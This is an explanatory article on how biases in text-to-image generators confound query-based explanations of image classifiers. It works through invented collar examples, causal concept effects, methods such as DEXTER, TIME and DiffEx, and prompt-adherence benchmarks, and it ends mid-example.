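# Text-to-image generator bias as a confound in query-based explanations of image classifiers

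## What a classifier's score on a generated image measures

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. The scores usually lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, for example 0.82 for "pet", 0.11 for "wild animal" and 0.07 for "toy", so people read them as probabilities. But the network's last layer forces them into that form, and labels scored 0.82 are not necessarily correct 82% of the time. This hardly matters for explaining the classifier, as long as the score changes when the relevant part of the picture changes.

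When people cannot inspect a classifier's internals, as is often the case, they can still send it chosen images and read the outputs. An account of the classifier's behaviour based on these outputs is a query-based explanation, and the classifier under study is the target classifier. The explanation uses concepts, which are visual properties a person can name, such as a collar, stripes or snow. To test whether a collar matters, the experimenter needs pictures with and without collars, but collections of photographs rarely contain the right pairs. A text-to-image model, the generator, can produce as many as needed. However, the scores then depend on both models, so patterns introduced by the generator can be mistaken for the classifier's behaviour.

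### From prompt to image to score

Many text-to-image generators are diffusion models. During training, the developers add random noise to captioned images, and a network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy image and its caption. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise in it, subtracts part of that estimate, and repeats this for tens of steps until a clean image remains. At every step, the network also receives the prompt, which a text encoder has converted into a list of numbers. The random starting noise is fixed by a number called the seed. Repeating a prompt with the same model, settings and seed produces practically the same image, while changing only the seed produces a different one.

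The generator produces an image from a prompt and a seed, and the target classifier scores that image. An experimenter typically generates many images per prompt with different seeds, records the classifier's score for the label of interest on each, and compares the averages across prompts.

A chain of this kind can also be built without a diffusion model or a written prompt. In *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models*, McDuff, Ma and colleagues (2019) tested commercial face classifiers with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that tries to distinguish real images from fakes. Their GAN generated a face from a race and gender label and 100 random numbers. They warned that such a model can generate a man when the label specifies a woman, and that anyone who uses it to judge a classifier has to measure the generator's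 errors first.

Even a generator without such errors has to fill in details that the prompt leaves open. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022) gives the example of "a painting of a horse", which could describe a picture in a painterly style or a picture of a room with a framed painting in it. Most unspecified details are more ordinary. The prompt "a photo of a dog wearing a collar" doesn't specify the breed, the lighting, the camera angle, or whether the picture includes a sofa or a hand holding a lead, but the generator must still set every pixel. It fills in these details using regularities in its training images. If captions that mention collars mostly accompany pictures of living rooms, prompts containing "collar" will tend to produce living rooms too.

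The experimenter therefore controls the words but only loosely controls everything else. Reusing the seed fixes only the starting noise. The new words affect every step after that, so the background can change along with the collar.

### The prompt effect and the concept effect

The prompt effect is the change in the classifier's average score when the prompt changes. It is easily confused with the concept effect, which is the change in the average score when only the concept changes in the image. An experimenter measures the prompt effect but usually wants to know the concept effect.

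The second quantity has a standard formal definition. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, treat an image as the output of some generative process whose inputs are a set of concepts, each present or absent, plus random noise. They then define the causal concept effect as

E[ f(I) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(I) | do(C = 0) ]

Here I is the image, f(I) is the classifier's score on it, C is the concept, and E is the average over images from that process. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, do(C = 1) means setting the concept to "present" directly, while the other inputs keep the values they would have had anyway.

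A concept effect is always defined relative to a particular process for producing images. Goyal and colleagues mention two such processes. In the natural one, streets, cars, light and lenses produce photographs. In a much simpler one, somebody pastes a fixed picture of a car onto an existing image. A diffusion model would be a third, and the same classifier can have a different concept effect under each.

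The definition also assumes that one concept can change alone. This fails for concepts that exclude each other, as Goyal and colleagues note, and it is unclear what it means when one property causes another. Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, hold that an intervention should include its consequences. For example, snow on the ground makes a scene brighter. On their view the extra brightness is part of the effect of snow, while on the strict reading of "nothing else changes" the experimenter should darken the picture again. Either answer can be reasonable, but the experimenter has to state which one the explanation uses. The living room is an easier case, because putting a collar on a dog does not move the dog indoors.

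How far apart can the two effects lie? Suppose the score is linear in the attributes of the image. It starts at a constant a, gains b if the concept is present, and gains some amount g for each other attribute that is present, with a separate g for each attribute. The average of a property coded 1 for present and 0 for absent is just the share of images that have it. So the average score under a prompt is a, plus b times the share of images showing the concept, plus the g of every other attribute times the share showing that attribute. Subtract the average for one prompt from the average for the other, and a drops out:

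prompt effect = b × (change in the share of images showing the concept) + the sum over other attributes of g × (change in that attribute's share)

In this formula, b is the concept effect. If the concept appears in none of the images without the new words and in all of them with the new words, the first term equals b. This term shrinks when prompt adherence is poor, meaning that the generated images often fail to show what the prompt specifies.

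Everything in the sum is contamination. An attribute contributes only if its share changes between the two sets of images and the classifier responds to it. Such an attribute is a confounding attribute. If the generator turns every terrier into a spaniel, this adds nothing to the sum as long as the classifier scores the two breeds alike. The background also contributes nothing if it doesn't change between the two sets, even when the classifier depends heavily on it.

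### An invented example

In this invented example, a classifier scores pictures of dogs for the label "pet". Its score doesn't depend on collars. It gives 0.9 to any dog indoors and 0.5 to any dog outdoors. The experimenter uses a generator to make one set of images from a plain prompt and another from the same prompt with three words added.

| Prompt | Indoors | Outdoors | Average "pet" score |
|---|---|---|---|
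| "a photo of a dog" | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66 |
| "a photo of a dog wearing a collar" | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 |

The prompt effect is 0.16, and the background accounts for all of it. In the formula, b is 0, g for "indoors" is 0.4, and the indoor share rises by 0.4, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. An experimenter who looks only at the averages will wrongly report that the classifier uses collars as evidence for "pet".

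Generating more images does not remove the confound. The prompt effect is 0.16, so ten thousand images per prompt would narrow the error bars around that value and make the result look more convincing.

Generator bias can also hide a feature that a classifier uses. A second invented classifier gives dogs a score of 0.7 indoors and 0.3 outdoors, and adds 0.16 for a collar in either place. The generator places more dogs outdoors when the prompt mentions a collar, so the indoor share falls from 80% to 40%. The average score is 0.62 both with and without collars, so the experiment doesn't detect that the classifier uses them.

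Real generators can change one attribute when steered to change another. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used a GAN to generate faces with different hair lengths to test gender classifiers. When they steered the generator towards shorter hair, the faces also became more masculine, so a change in a classifier's output could have come from either difference. They adjusted the steering to suppress this effect and had people annotate the images in case other changes remained.

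### What interactions add

The linear formula assumes that a collar changes the score by the same amount indoors and outdoors. Suppose instead, in the same invented setting, that a collar raises the score from 0.5 to 0.7 outdoors but has no effect indoors, where the score is already 0.9. With no collars and 40% of the dogs indoors, the average is 0.66, as before. With collars on all the dogs and 80% of them indoors, the average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86, so the prompt effect is 0.20.

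The collar's share of the 0.20 total depends on which change comes first. Adding the collars while 60% of the dogs are still outdoors contributes 0.12, and moving the dogs indoors then contributes 0.08. If the move comes first, it contributes 0.16 and the collars only 0.04. Neither order is more correct than the other. In the formula, an interaction adds a term equal to a coefficient multiplied by the change in the share of images that have both attributes.

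When a concept interacts with the background, it has no single effect on the classifier's score. The effect is 0.2 outdoors and zero indoors, and the average depends on the mix of backgrounds. Because the generator sets that mix, two experimenters using different generators can both run their experiments correctly on the same classifier and report different concept effects.

Interactions are to be expected. A score that cannot rise above 1 cannot keep increasing by fixed amounts, so some departure from the linear formula is nearly certain when scores are close to 0 or 1. Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted a model of the same form to their classifiers' errors, with one coefficient per annotated attribute. They held that a coefficient can count as a causal effect only if a linear model fits reasonably well, includes every relevant attribute, and leaves out attributes that the one under study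 influences. Because an error also lies between 0 and 1, they used logistic regression in their experiments, where the coefficients describe changes in log odds. They still found some non-linear influences between attributes, and they suspected that earrings, which had not been annotated, also mattered. For query-based explanation, the decomposition is best used to identify which shares and sensitivities to investigate, with its coefficients treated as approximations.

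### Conditioning on a concept and intervening on it

The collar example illustrates a general distinction in causal inference between conditioning and intervening. Conditioning on a concept means selecting the images that have it, while intervening means adding the concept to an image that would otherwise lack it or removing it from one that would otherwise have it.

Goyal and colleagues illustrate the difference with bicycles and cars. In their hypothetical training set the two often appear together, but the classifier has learned to recognise bicycles without using the cars. The average "bicycle" score is higher among images that contain cars, because more of those images contain bicycles, but editing the cars out of images with bicycles barely changes the score.

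They also measured the gap on a toy dataset where they could intervene exactly. Each image held one red or green bar, and a small network learned to tell whether it was horizontal or vertical. In one version, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red. Changing only the colour of the bars gave a causal concept effect of 0.00, but the plain difference in average score between red and green bars was 0.21. The collar arithmetic accounts for nearly all of that difference. With classes of equal size, 60% of the red bars are horizontal against 40% of the green ones, so a classifier that uses only orientation shows a gap of about 0.20. In a more extreme version, where 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical bars were red, the network did learn to use colour, but the plain difference of 1.00 overstated the true effect of 0.58.

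Text classifiers raise the same problem. *CEBaB* (2022) is a benchmark that supplies the actual change in a text model's predictions when a concept changes. It tested several leading concept-based explanation methods against these changes, and most did no better than a simple baseline.

An image generator can also either condition on an attribute or intervene on it. *CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with moustaches. Conditioning on "moustache" produces only men, because only men have moustaches in the training photographs, while intervening on it produces men and women in their usual proportions, all with moustaches. To make intervention possible, Kocaoglu and colleagues had to supply a graph of which labels cause which others and build the generator around it.

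An ordinary text-to-image model has no such graph. It is trained to model the distribution of images given a caption, so it conditions on the caption by construction. Parafita and Vitrià point out that any generator without the causal structure samples from the distribution of the observed data, while an intervention requires a different distribution. They also warn that an image editor that learns to produce only realistic pictures may fail to add a moustache to a woman's face, or may start removing the features that made the face look like a woman's. One of the two editors they discuss did add the moustache, but its results got worse as they changed more attributes at once.

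Text-to-image models still tend to add whatever usually accompanies a concept, though less than they used to. Current models can draw many combinations that rarely occur in photographs, so "pure conditioning" would overstate this tendency. However, *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes conventional diffusion methods as limited by what it calls common knowledge bias, and reports that they struggle to render objects with unusual attributes faithfully.

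Goyal and colleagues tried to intervene on the concept directly with a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a short code and redraws them from it. It had separate inputs for the class and the concept, so they could switch the concept while holding the class and the rest of the code fixed. On the bars, its estimates were 0.02 and 0.59, against true values of 0.00 and 0.58. But they cautioned that a generator trained on confounded images may draw cars when the input specifies bicycles, and they expected their method to reduce confounding but probably not remove it. A text prompt gives less control than their method because it has no separate input to hold the background fixed.

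*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) represents an image as x = α(z, w), where z holds the named concepts, w holds everything else that varies, and α maps both to pixels. The measured effect of changing z is correct only if w keeps the same distribution whatever value the experimenter gives z. In the collar example, the background is part of w, and the share of indoor backgrounds rises from 40% to 80%. The framework assumes that z and w are independent, but whether a given generator meets that assumption has to be measured.

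The experimenter manipulates the prompt. If seeds are drawn at random for each prompt, the difference between the average scores is an unbiased estimate of the causal effect of the words on the score. Political scientists face a similar situation in survey experiments. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) discusses a study in which respondents read about a country developing nuclear weapons and say whether they would support attacking it. Some versions call the country a democracy and others say it is not one. Random assignment yields the effect of the wording, but the word "democracy" also changes where respondents suppose the country is, so this effect may differ from the effect of believing that the country is a democracy. The two effects are the same only if the wording affects the answer solely through that belief, a condition statisticians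 call an exclusion restriction. Only 14% of the scenario-based survey experiments reviewed in the paper showed any awareness of the problem.

They also found evidence that respondents fill in missing details roughly according to how attributes occur together in the real world. The imbalance in such an experiment therefore resembles the confounding in an observational study of the same subject, and researchers can predict it. Generators should behave similarly, given how they learn. To guess what else the word "collar" will add to an image, an experimenter could look at a few hundred captioned photographs of dogs with collars.

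### Three claims of rising strength

A result such as "adding the word *collar* raised the score by 0.16" can support three different statements.

The weakest claim is that adding the words to the prompt raises the classifier's average score with this generator and these settings. Testing enough images generated from random seeds establishes this. The claim is true in the collar example, and it may be all someone needs if they plan to run this classifier on this generator's images.

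A stronger claim is that a collar raises the score of an image from this generator when nothing else changes. This claim is about the causal concept effect, with the generator as the generative process, and it is false in the collar example. To support such a claim, the experimenter has to show that no confounding attribute changed along with the concept, or measure those that did and adjust for them.

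The strongest statement is about photographs, and readers of an explanation usually take away this one. It requires everything the previous statement requires, and also that the effect persists across the synthetic-to-natural shift, the systematic difference between generated images and photographs of the same things. If a generator draws every collar as a glossy red band and the classifier responds to glossy red bands, the concept effect in generated images is real, and controlling the backgrounds will not remove it. But the effect may be zero on photographs of dogs in worn brown leather collars.

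Even a large amount of evidence for a weaker statement is not evidence for a stronger one. A null result for the weaker statement does not rule out the stronger one either. For example, the second invented classifier averages 0.62 under both prompts, so it shows no prompt effect, but it could still add 0.16 to the score for every collar in a photograph.

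## Choosing how the query images are made

An experimenter can write the prompts for the query images, let an algorithm search for prompts that raise the classifier's score, or have a generator edit existing photographs. This choice determines what stays the same between the compared images, and so how easily the generator can introduce a confounding attribute. It also determines what access to the classifier the experimenter needs. Some methods use only the classifier's outputs, while others use gradients, which measure how the score changes with a small change in each input. Computing gradients normally requires a copy of the network.

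### Fresh images from written prompts

The collar example used the simplest design, with two prompts that differ only in the words for the concept. This design requires no photographs and no access beyond the outputs. The generator's settings stay fixed, as does the starting noise if the experimenter reuses the seeds, but the generator can still change everything else in the picture.

A language model can write hundreds of prompts, which gives more varied scenes than a single template. But it may also associate collars with certain scenes. If it writes prompts for dogs with collars separately from prompts for dogs without them, it may mention sofas more often when there is a collar, so the prompts themselves would place more of the collared dogs indoors. To avoid this, the experimenter can have the language model describe the scenes first, then copy each description and add a collar to only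 one version.

McDuff and colleagues used an early form of this approach in 2019, with race and gender labels instead of a prompt. To check their GAN, they had five people judge 400 generated faces, and the majority disagreed with the intended gender on only seven. They then tested two commercial services. IBM's failed to detect 16.9% of the faces generated as Black, but only 3.96% of those generated as Northeast Asian. It got the gender wrong on 20.0% of the Northeast Asian faces, compared with 8.26% of all faces.

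The raters judged gender and image quality, but not race or other traits that might differ between the groups. McDuff and colleagues suspected that facial hair, fringes and make-up contributed to the gender errors on Northeast Asian faces. Their GAN learned from photographs of well-known people. If men in those photographs wear make-up more often than men in general, part of the 20.0% comes from the generator's training data.

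They also tried replacing random sampling with a search. After each image, a statistical model estimated which generator settings were likely to cause an error. The program then chose the next face using that estimate plus a bonus for faces unlike the failures it had already found. Over 400 images, the search found almost 50% more failures of IBM's service than random sampling. It used only the classifier's outputs, so it worked on services whose internals outsiders could not see.

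### Prompts optimised to raise the score

With gradients, a program can search over text instead of a few labels. *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) replaces a word of the prompt with an adjustable list of numbers. The program generates an image, computes the classifier's score for a chosen class, and uses the gradient to adjust the numbers so that later images score higher. It uses new starting noise each time so that the numbers don't come to fit one particular noise pattern. The final numbers need not match any real word, so the explanation consists mainly of images. For the "bee" class of one classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the images showed flowers and no bees.

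Pennisi and colleagues compared DiffExplainer with an older method that searched the inputs of a GAN and kept producing images of bees. They argued that the GAN's images reflect its training data rather than the features the classifier uses, and that a search over text can reach beyond that data. But DiffExplainer's diffusion model also learned from a particular set of images, so the same objection applies to it, even though it covers far more subjects.

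*Diffexplainer* also tested its method on 90 classes from Salient ImageNet. For each class, people had labelled a classifier's five most important internal features as "core" if they belonged to the object and "spurious" if they belonged to something else, such as the background. DiffExplainer generated images for each feature and counted the feature as spurious if the object filled too little of the picture. Among animate classes whose features were all core or all spurious, it agreed with the human labels more than 80% of the time. For classes with a mixture, agreement fell to about 50%, roughly the level expected by chance. Pennisi and colleagues attributed this to errors in the human labels. They also reported that with some seeds the search got stuck and produced unclear images.

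Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, changed the method so that the search returns real words. Their system works as follows:

1. The prompt begins with "a picture of a", followed by one blank or by six blanks joined with "with" and "and".
2. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, fills the blanks. An adjustable list of 768 numbers in front of the prompt influences which words it picks.
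3. Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available text-to-image model, generates an image from the completed prompt.
4. The target classifier scores the image for the chosen class.
5. The program passes gradients back through the classifier, the generator and the word choice, and adjusts the 768 numbers to raise the score. Everything else stays unchanged.
6. These steps repeat, for between 1,000 and 5,000 rounds depending on the task.

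Picking a word is an all-or-nothing choice, which would normally block the gradient. DEXTER uses a standard approximation, the Gumbel-softmax, to let it through. The gradient was still too weak after passing through so many steps, so Carnemolla and colleagues added a second objective. For each blank, the program records the word whose images have had the best average result so far, and it also trains the 768 numbers to make BERT pick that word.

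To write an explanation, DEXTER collects 50 images that the classifier assigns to the class, and the language model GPT-4o mini captions each one. A second instance of GPT-4o mini reads the captions and writes a report on what the classifier responds to and whether it is biased. The method needs no photographs, but it does need gradients, so it cannot explain a commercial service that returns only scores.

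### How optimisation can select a generator habit

A search of this kind ranks prompts by the scores of their images, so it maximises the whole prompt effect, including the part that comes from confounding attributes. For example, the invented dog classifier, which gives 0.9 indoors and 0.5 outdoors, might also add 0.1 for a tennis ball in either place. If adding "with a tennis ball" to the prompt leaves 40% of the dogs indoors, the average score rises from 0.66 to 0.76. If adding "wearing a collar" instead puts 80% of the dogs indoors, the average rises to 0.82, so a search that compares the two prompts will return "collar" even though collars don't affect the classifier's score.

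A larger search makes the problem worse. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, and for some of them the generator will also change other parts of the image in ways that happen to raise the score. The search keeps these words and discards words whose side effects lower the score, including some that name features the classifier really uses. The prompt effect of a winning word therefore tends to overstate its concept effect. This is similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the value most.

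DEXTER compares words by their average result over all the images generated with them. This reduces the effect of a random seed that happens to give a high result, but not of the generator's systematic biases.

The captions can help somewhat. In the dog example, they would mention living rooms as well as collars, so the report might name the right feature. But the captions describe everything visible in the images, and the language model that reads them is given no information about which part raised the score.

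### What DEXTER's experiments measured

The main experiment used 30 ImageNet classes. According to the human labels, 15 had only spurious features and 15 had only core features. For each class and prompt type, Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 images and counted how many the classifier assigned to the class.

| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.06% | 86.40% | 64.73% |
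| Description written by ChatGPT | 41.20% | 78.53% | 59.87% |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33.20% | 47.66% | 39.83% |
| DEXTER | 63.00% | 87.86% | 75.43% |

DEXTER's advantage over the plain class name comes almost entirely from the spurious classes. Results varied widely between classes, with a standard deviation of about 31 percentage points for DEXTER on the spurious ones. The method depended on the second training objective, without which the six-blank version averaged only 11.83%. The experiment shows that the search finds prompts that produce Stable Diffusion images this classifier responds to, but not whether the classifier is responding to the concepts named in the prompts or to something else Stable Diffusion generates with them.

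Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether biases in BERT or Stable Diffusion affect the result. When they started the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", the average was 76.8%, compared with 75.4% for a normal start. This is good evidence that the starting word matters little. But Stable Diffusion generated the images in both conditions, so any bias it has would affect both numbers equally.

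In another test, they added visual cues from DEXTER's reports to the plain prompts. The average rose from 64.73% to 81.06%, a gain of 16.33 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.43 to 25.24). Twenty classes improved, seven stayed the same and three got worse. They concluded that the cues describe features the classifier uses. However, the gain came from changing the prompts, which can also change how well the generator draws the object. "A picture of a puck" gave 0%, and adding ice hockey and player confrontations to the prompt gave 79%. The classifier may use hockey players as evidence for a puck, but the longer prompt may also have made Stable Diffusion draw a recognisable hockey puck for the first time.

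The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that applied DEXTER's explanations to photographs. The Waterbirds dataset shows most landbirds on land and most waterbirds on water, so a classifier trained on it can rely on the background. DEXTER's words for the two classes all described surroundings: "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. Carnemolla and colleagues then used these words to sort the training photographs into birds in usual and unusual surroundings, and trained a new classifier to do well on every group. Its accuracy on the worst group was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training. Two methods that found the groups from photographs reached 90.7% and 92.4%.

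The same procedure is harder to interpret for a classifier of blonde hair trained on celebrity photographs, where the words were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl". Few of the blonde people in the training data were men, so the classifier may well use gender. But if Stable Diffusion often draws women with blonde hair, "woman" could also score highest for a classifier that responds only to hair.

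The written reports may also reflect more than the classifier's bias. Carnemolla and colleagues trained one classifier to separate people in their twenties from people in their fifties using balanced photographs, and another using too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. This comes close to testing on a classifier whose rule is known, as was done for three other explanation systems, DEPICT, GIFT and the self-reflective agent SAIA. One hundred participants, who knew about the gender imbalance, rated the reports 4.01 out of 5 on average. But the report on the biased "twenties" class begins with skin tone and facial features and mentions only a slight overrepresentation of men, although the experimenters had changed only the gender balance. The emphasis on skin tone could come from the classifier, from the faces Stable Diffusion usually draws, or from the captions,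 which were written under instructions to describe ethnicity.

DEXTER also labeled the "baseball player" class as biased in four ImageNet classifiers, and Carnemolla and colleagues took this as a sign of bias in the dataset. But Stable Diffusion made the images for all four, so bias in the generator would produce the same result.

They state two limitations, the computing time of about ten minutes per class and the risk of sexual or otherwise unsafe images, which they reduce with a filter. They also conclude that the system avoids passing on biases from its component models, but the experiments do not support this for Stable Diffusion.

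### Editing photographs

Editing keeps more of the image fixed than either kind of fresh generation. A dog that was indoors before the edit should still be indoors afterwards, though the generator can change anything it redraws. Each edited image also has its own original, so the experimenter can compare scores pair by pair.

*Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) presents TIME, which edits a photograph until the classifier assigns it to a different class. TIME needs only the classifier's predictions and training images.

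The program first learns a made-up word for the general look of the dataset, for example that every picture is a centred face. It leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts only the numbers that represent the word, until prompts containing the word help the generator remove noise from the training images. It then learns a made-up word for each class in the same way, using only the images that the classifier assigned to that class.

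TIME edits a photograph by running the diffusion process backwards to turn the picture partly into noise, using a prompt that contains the word for the picture's current class. It then removes the noise using the word for the other class, while steering away from the current one. If the classifier's prediction doesn't change, TIME repeats the process with more noise or stronger steering.

A confounding attribute can enter through the class words, because each word captures whatever the images in its class have in common, whether or not the classifier uses it. In Goyal and colleagues' bicycle example, images that the classifier labels "bicycle" also contain more cars. A word learned from these images could come to mean bicycles with cars, and the edits would then add cars even though the classifier ignores them.

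On celebrity faces, TIME changed the classifier's answer about smiling for 97.1% of images and its answer about age for 89.9%. TIME's age edits changed an average of 4.19 facial attributes, while those from DiME and ACE, two methods that use gradients, changed roughly 1.5 to 2.1. A face recognition system still identified the same person in 79.3% of TIME's age edits, compared with at least 95% for DiME and ACE.

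Jeanneret and colleagues also measured the trade-off between changing the classifier's answer and preserving the image. In their smile experiments, the mildest settings changed 30.1% of the answers, and the edited faces had a similarity of 0.90 to the originals. The strongest settings changed 95.0% of the answers but reduced the similarity to 0.63.

The TIME paper reports driving scenes as a limit of the method. For a classifier that decides whether a car should stop or move forward, TIME altered most of each scene and still changed only 81.8% of the classifier's decisions. Some edits that turned "stop" into "move forward" both removed red lights and added motion blur, so they don't show which change affected the decision.

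*Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) presents DiffEx, a method that makes edits based on named attributes. A vision-language model uses a few example images to generate a hierarchy of attributes, such as beak, beak colour and yellow beak. A diffusion-based editor then applies each attribute to a set of photographs, and the classifier scores the results. DiffEx keeps the most influential attributes, tests more specific versions of them, and keeps a version only if it has more influence than the broader attribute. This procedure needs only the classifier's outputs.

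The two versions of the paper define influence differently. With f(xᵢ) for the score of photograph i, f(xᵢ′) for its score after the edit, and N for the number of photographs, the preprint uses the average size of the individual changes:

influence = (1/N) × Σ | f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ) |

The version published at the CVPR conference in 2025 uses the size of the average change:

influence = | (1/N) × Σ f(xᵢ′) − (1/N) × Σ f(xᵢ) |

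If an edit raises half of the scores by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2, its influence is 0.2 under the first definition and zero under the second. The first can therefore detect an attribute that raises the scores of some photographs and lowers those of others, but it also counts random score changes caused by the editing itself, which the second averages out. Neither definition removes a consistent shift caused by editing, but the experimenter can measure that shift with neutral edits.

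Kazimi and colleagues found that adding a collar made a cat-and-dog classifier much more likely to answer "dog". They suggested that dogs wore collars more often than cats in the classifier's training photographs. This is plausible, but the editing model probably also learned from pictures in which collars mostly appear on dogs. If it made the cats' faces slightly more dog-like while adding the collars, the "dog" score would rise even if the classifier ignored collars.

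Raters scored the edits lower on leaving other features unchanged (3.16 for birds and 3.20 for faces) than on general quality (3.39 and 3.66). In another study, participants named the correct bird attribute 88.4% of the time from DiffEx's images, compared with 76.5% for an older GAN-based method. The second result shows that people can recognise the edited features, but not that the classifier responds to them.

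### Comparing the designs

| Design | What stays fixed | What the generator can change | Access to the classifier | Photographs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompts, or labels as in McDuff and colleagues | Other words, settings and, if reused, seeds | Everything the prompt leaves open | Outputs | None |
| Optimised prompts, as in DiffExplainer and DEXTER | The fixed part of the prompt and the settings | Everything the prompt leaves open, with a preference for changes that raise the score | Gradients | None |
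| Edits with learned words, as in TIME | Part of the original photograph | Whatever is common in the other class, and sometimes the whole scene | Outputs | The training images, without labels |
| Edits with named attributes, as in DiffEx | Most of the original photograph, if the editor works well | Features near the concept or associated with it | Outputs | A sample |

Edits with named attributes are usually the best choice for testing a concept that takes up a small part of the picture, such as a collar. They lose much of their advantage when the concept is the setting, because the editor has to redraw most of the photograph to turn, say, summer into winter. Fresh images from written prompts may then be just as informative. Written prompts are also a good choice when the experimenter has no suitable photographs or when the classifier will be used on generated images.

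Optimised prompts are more useful when the experimenter has a copy of the network but doesn't yet know which concepts to test. If the experimenter can see only the network's outputs, DiffEx can search a list of candidate concepts, and TIME can suggest changes that weren't listed in advance, provided the images share a simple layout, as portraits do.

A concept found by any of these searches still needs a separate test, because the search selected it for its high score. The experimenter can add the concept to new photographs and remove it from others, preferably with a different generator, so that any bias in the first generator that may have raised the concept's score is less likely to affect the test.

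## Checking that the prompt produced the concept

With any of these designs, the scores can measure the effect of a collar only if the collar is in the pictures. The experimenter needs to check prompt adherence by counting collars in both sets of images, because "a photo of a dog" will also produce some dogs with collars.

### Ways a prompt can fail

The generator may leave the collar out, bury it in long fur, or put the collar or its color on the wrong thing. Given "a cat next to a dog wearing a red collar", it may put the collar on the cat or give the dog a reddish coat. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that such mix-ups, which happen when a prompt gives different attributes to different objects, cause many of the attribute errors in recent generators. A check that looks for a collar anywhere in the picture will miss them, so it should test whether the dog is wearing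 one.

A word can also have a sense that the experimenter didn't intend. If the prompt asks for a dog with a collar, the generator may produce a dog in a collared shirt. "Crane" can produce a bird or a building site. Adding a word such as "leather" usually makes the meaning clear, but it also makes every collar in the set leather.

Generators are especially unreliable at following negation, which matters because "a photo of a dog without a collar" seems the obvious comparison prompt. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, generated pairs of images from prompts that differed only in a negation, such as a country road with and without an ambulance. Human judges still saw the excluded concept in 87.3% of the negated images from two openly available generators, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512. They judged the concept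 to be present when requested and absent when excluded in only 6.2% of the pairs.

Gautam and colleagues also used automatic checkers to compute an index, which is the average score for the target under the positive prompt minus its average score under the negated one. A generator that always followed the instruction would score 1. The three openly available generators scored at most 0.038, and GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored about 0.09. Neither way of negating a prompt worked well, but replacing a word with its opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean", worked better than adding "no" or "not" (0.058 against 0.027 for FLUX.2).

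*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with attributes. Across eleven generators, 85.0% of images were correct when the prompt specified a colour ("a red cup"), but only 31.3% were correct when it excluded one ("a non-red cup"). The study did not test a control prompt that leaves out the colour, such as "a cup". Most cups aren't red, so that prompt would probably produce fewer red cups than "a non-red cup" does. For the same reason, a comparison prompt that doesn't mention collars is usually the better choice.

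Elfatairy and colleagues also required every named object to appear, because a generator can satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench. The same rule is useful here because a picture with no dog has no collar either, and its low "pet" score would look like evidence that collars matter.

### Adherence of current generators

The original GenEval benchmark, from 2023, uses simple prompts that specify one or two objects, a colour, a count or a position. GenEval 2 combines three to ten such elements in one prompt, for example a blue sheep playing with three pigs. Kamath and colleagues had people judge images generated for both benchmarks. Many recent systems first use a language model to add detail to the prompt, so the table gives the percentage of correct results without and with this rewriting.

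| Generator | GenEval, whole prompt | GenEval 2, single elements | GenEval 2, whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | 42.5 | 33.7 | 2.5 |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1 / 95.3 | 67.0 / 80.4 | 15.3 / 29.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 / 94.8 | 82.0 / 85.3 | 26.8 / 35.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 / 96.7 | 84.4 / 84.4 | 31.0 / 32.3 |

A prompt for a dog with a collar is about as simple as the old GenEval prompts, so a recent generator should usually draw it correctly. But an experimenter who describes the background to control it ("on a grey carpet, to the left of a green armchair") is writing a prompt like those in GenEval 2, and some of those controls will fail. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but placed them correctly relative to each other only 60% of the time.

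Results from 2026 are consistent with this. In Elfatairy and colleagues' tests, the best generator on prompts with a single positive statement, FLUX.2-dev, got 76.3% of images right across colours, materials and spatial relations. With two positive and two negated statements, no generator got more than 8.4% right. *CAST* (2026) reports that FLUX.2-dev came close to a perfect score on only 18.8% of the GenEval 2 prompts and Qwen-Image-2512 on 11.6%. None of these tests includes GPT-Image-2 or GPT-Image-2.5, two later models cited in *GenOlympiad* (2026), so the newest generators may do better.

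Benchmark figures can help in choosing a generator, but they can't replace counting how many of the experimenter's own images show the concept. If 60 of 100 labelled images from a prompt show it, the estimated share is 60%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

### How missing concepts shrink a real effect

In another invented example, a collar raises the classifier's score by 0.30. Collars appear in 60% of the images whose prompt mentions them and in 10% of the others. If nothing else differs between the two sets, then

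prompt effect = 0.30 × (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.15

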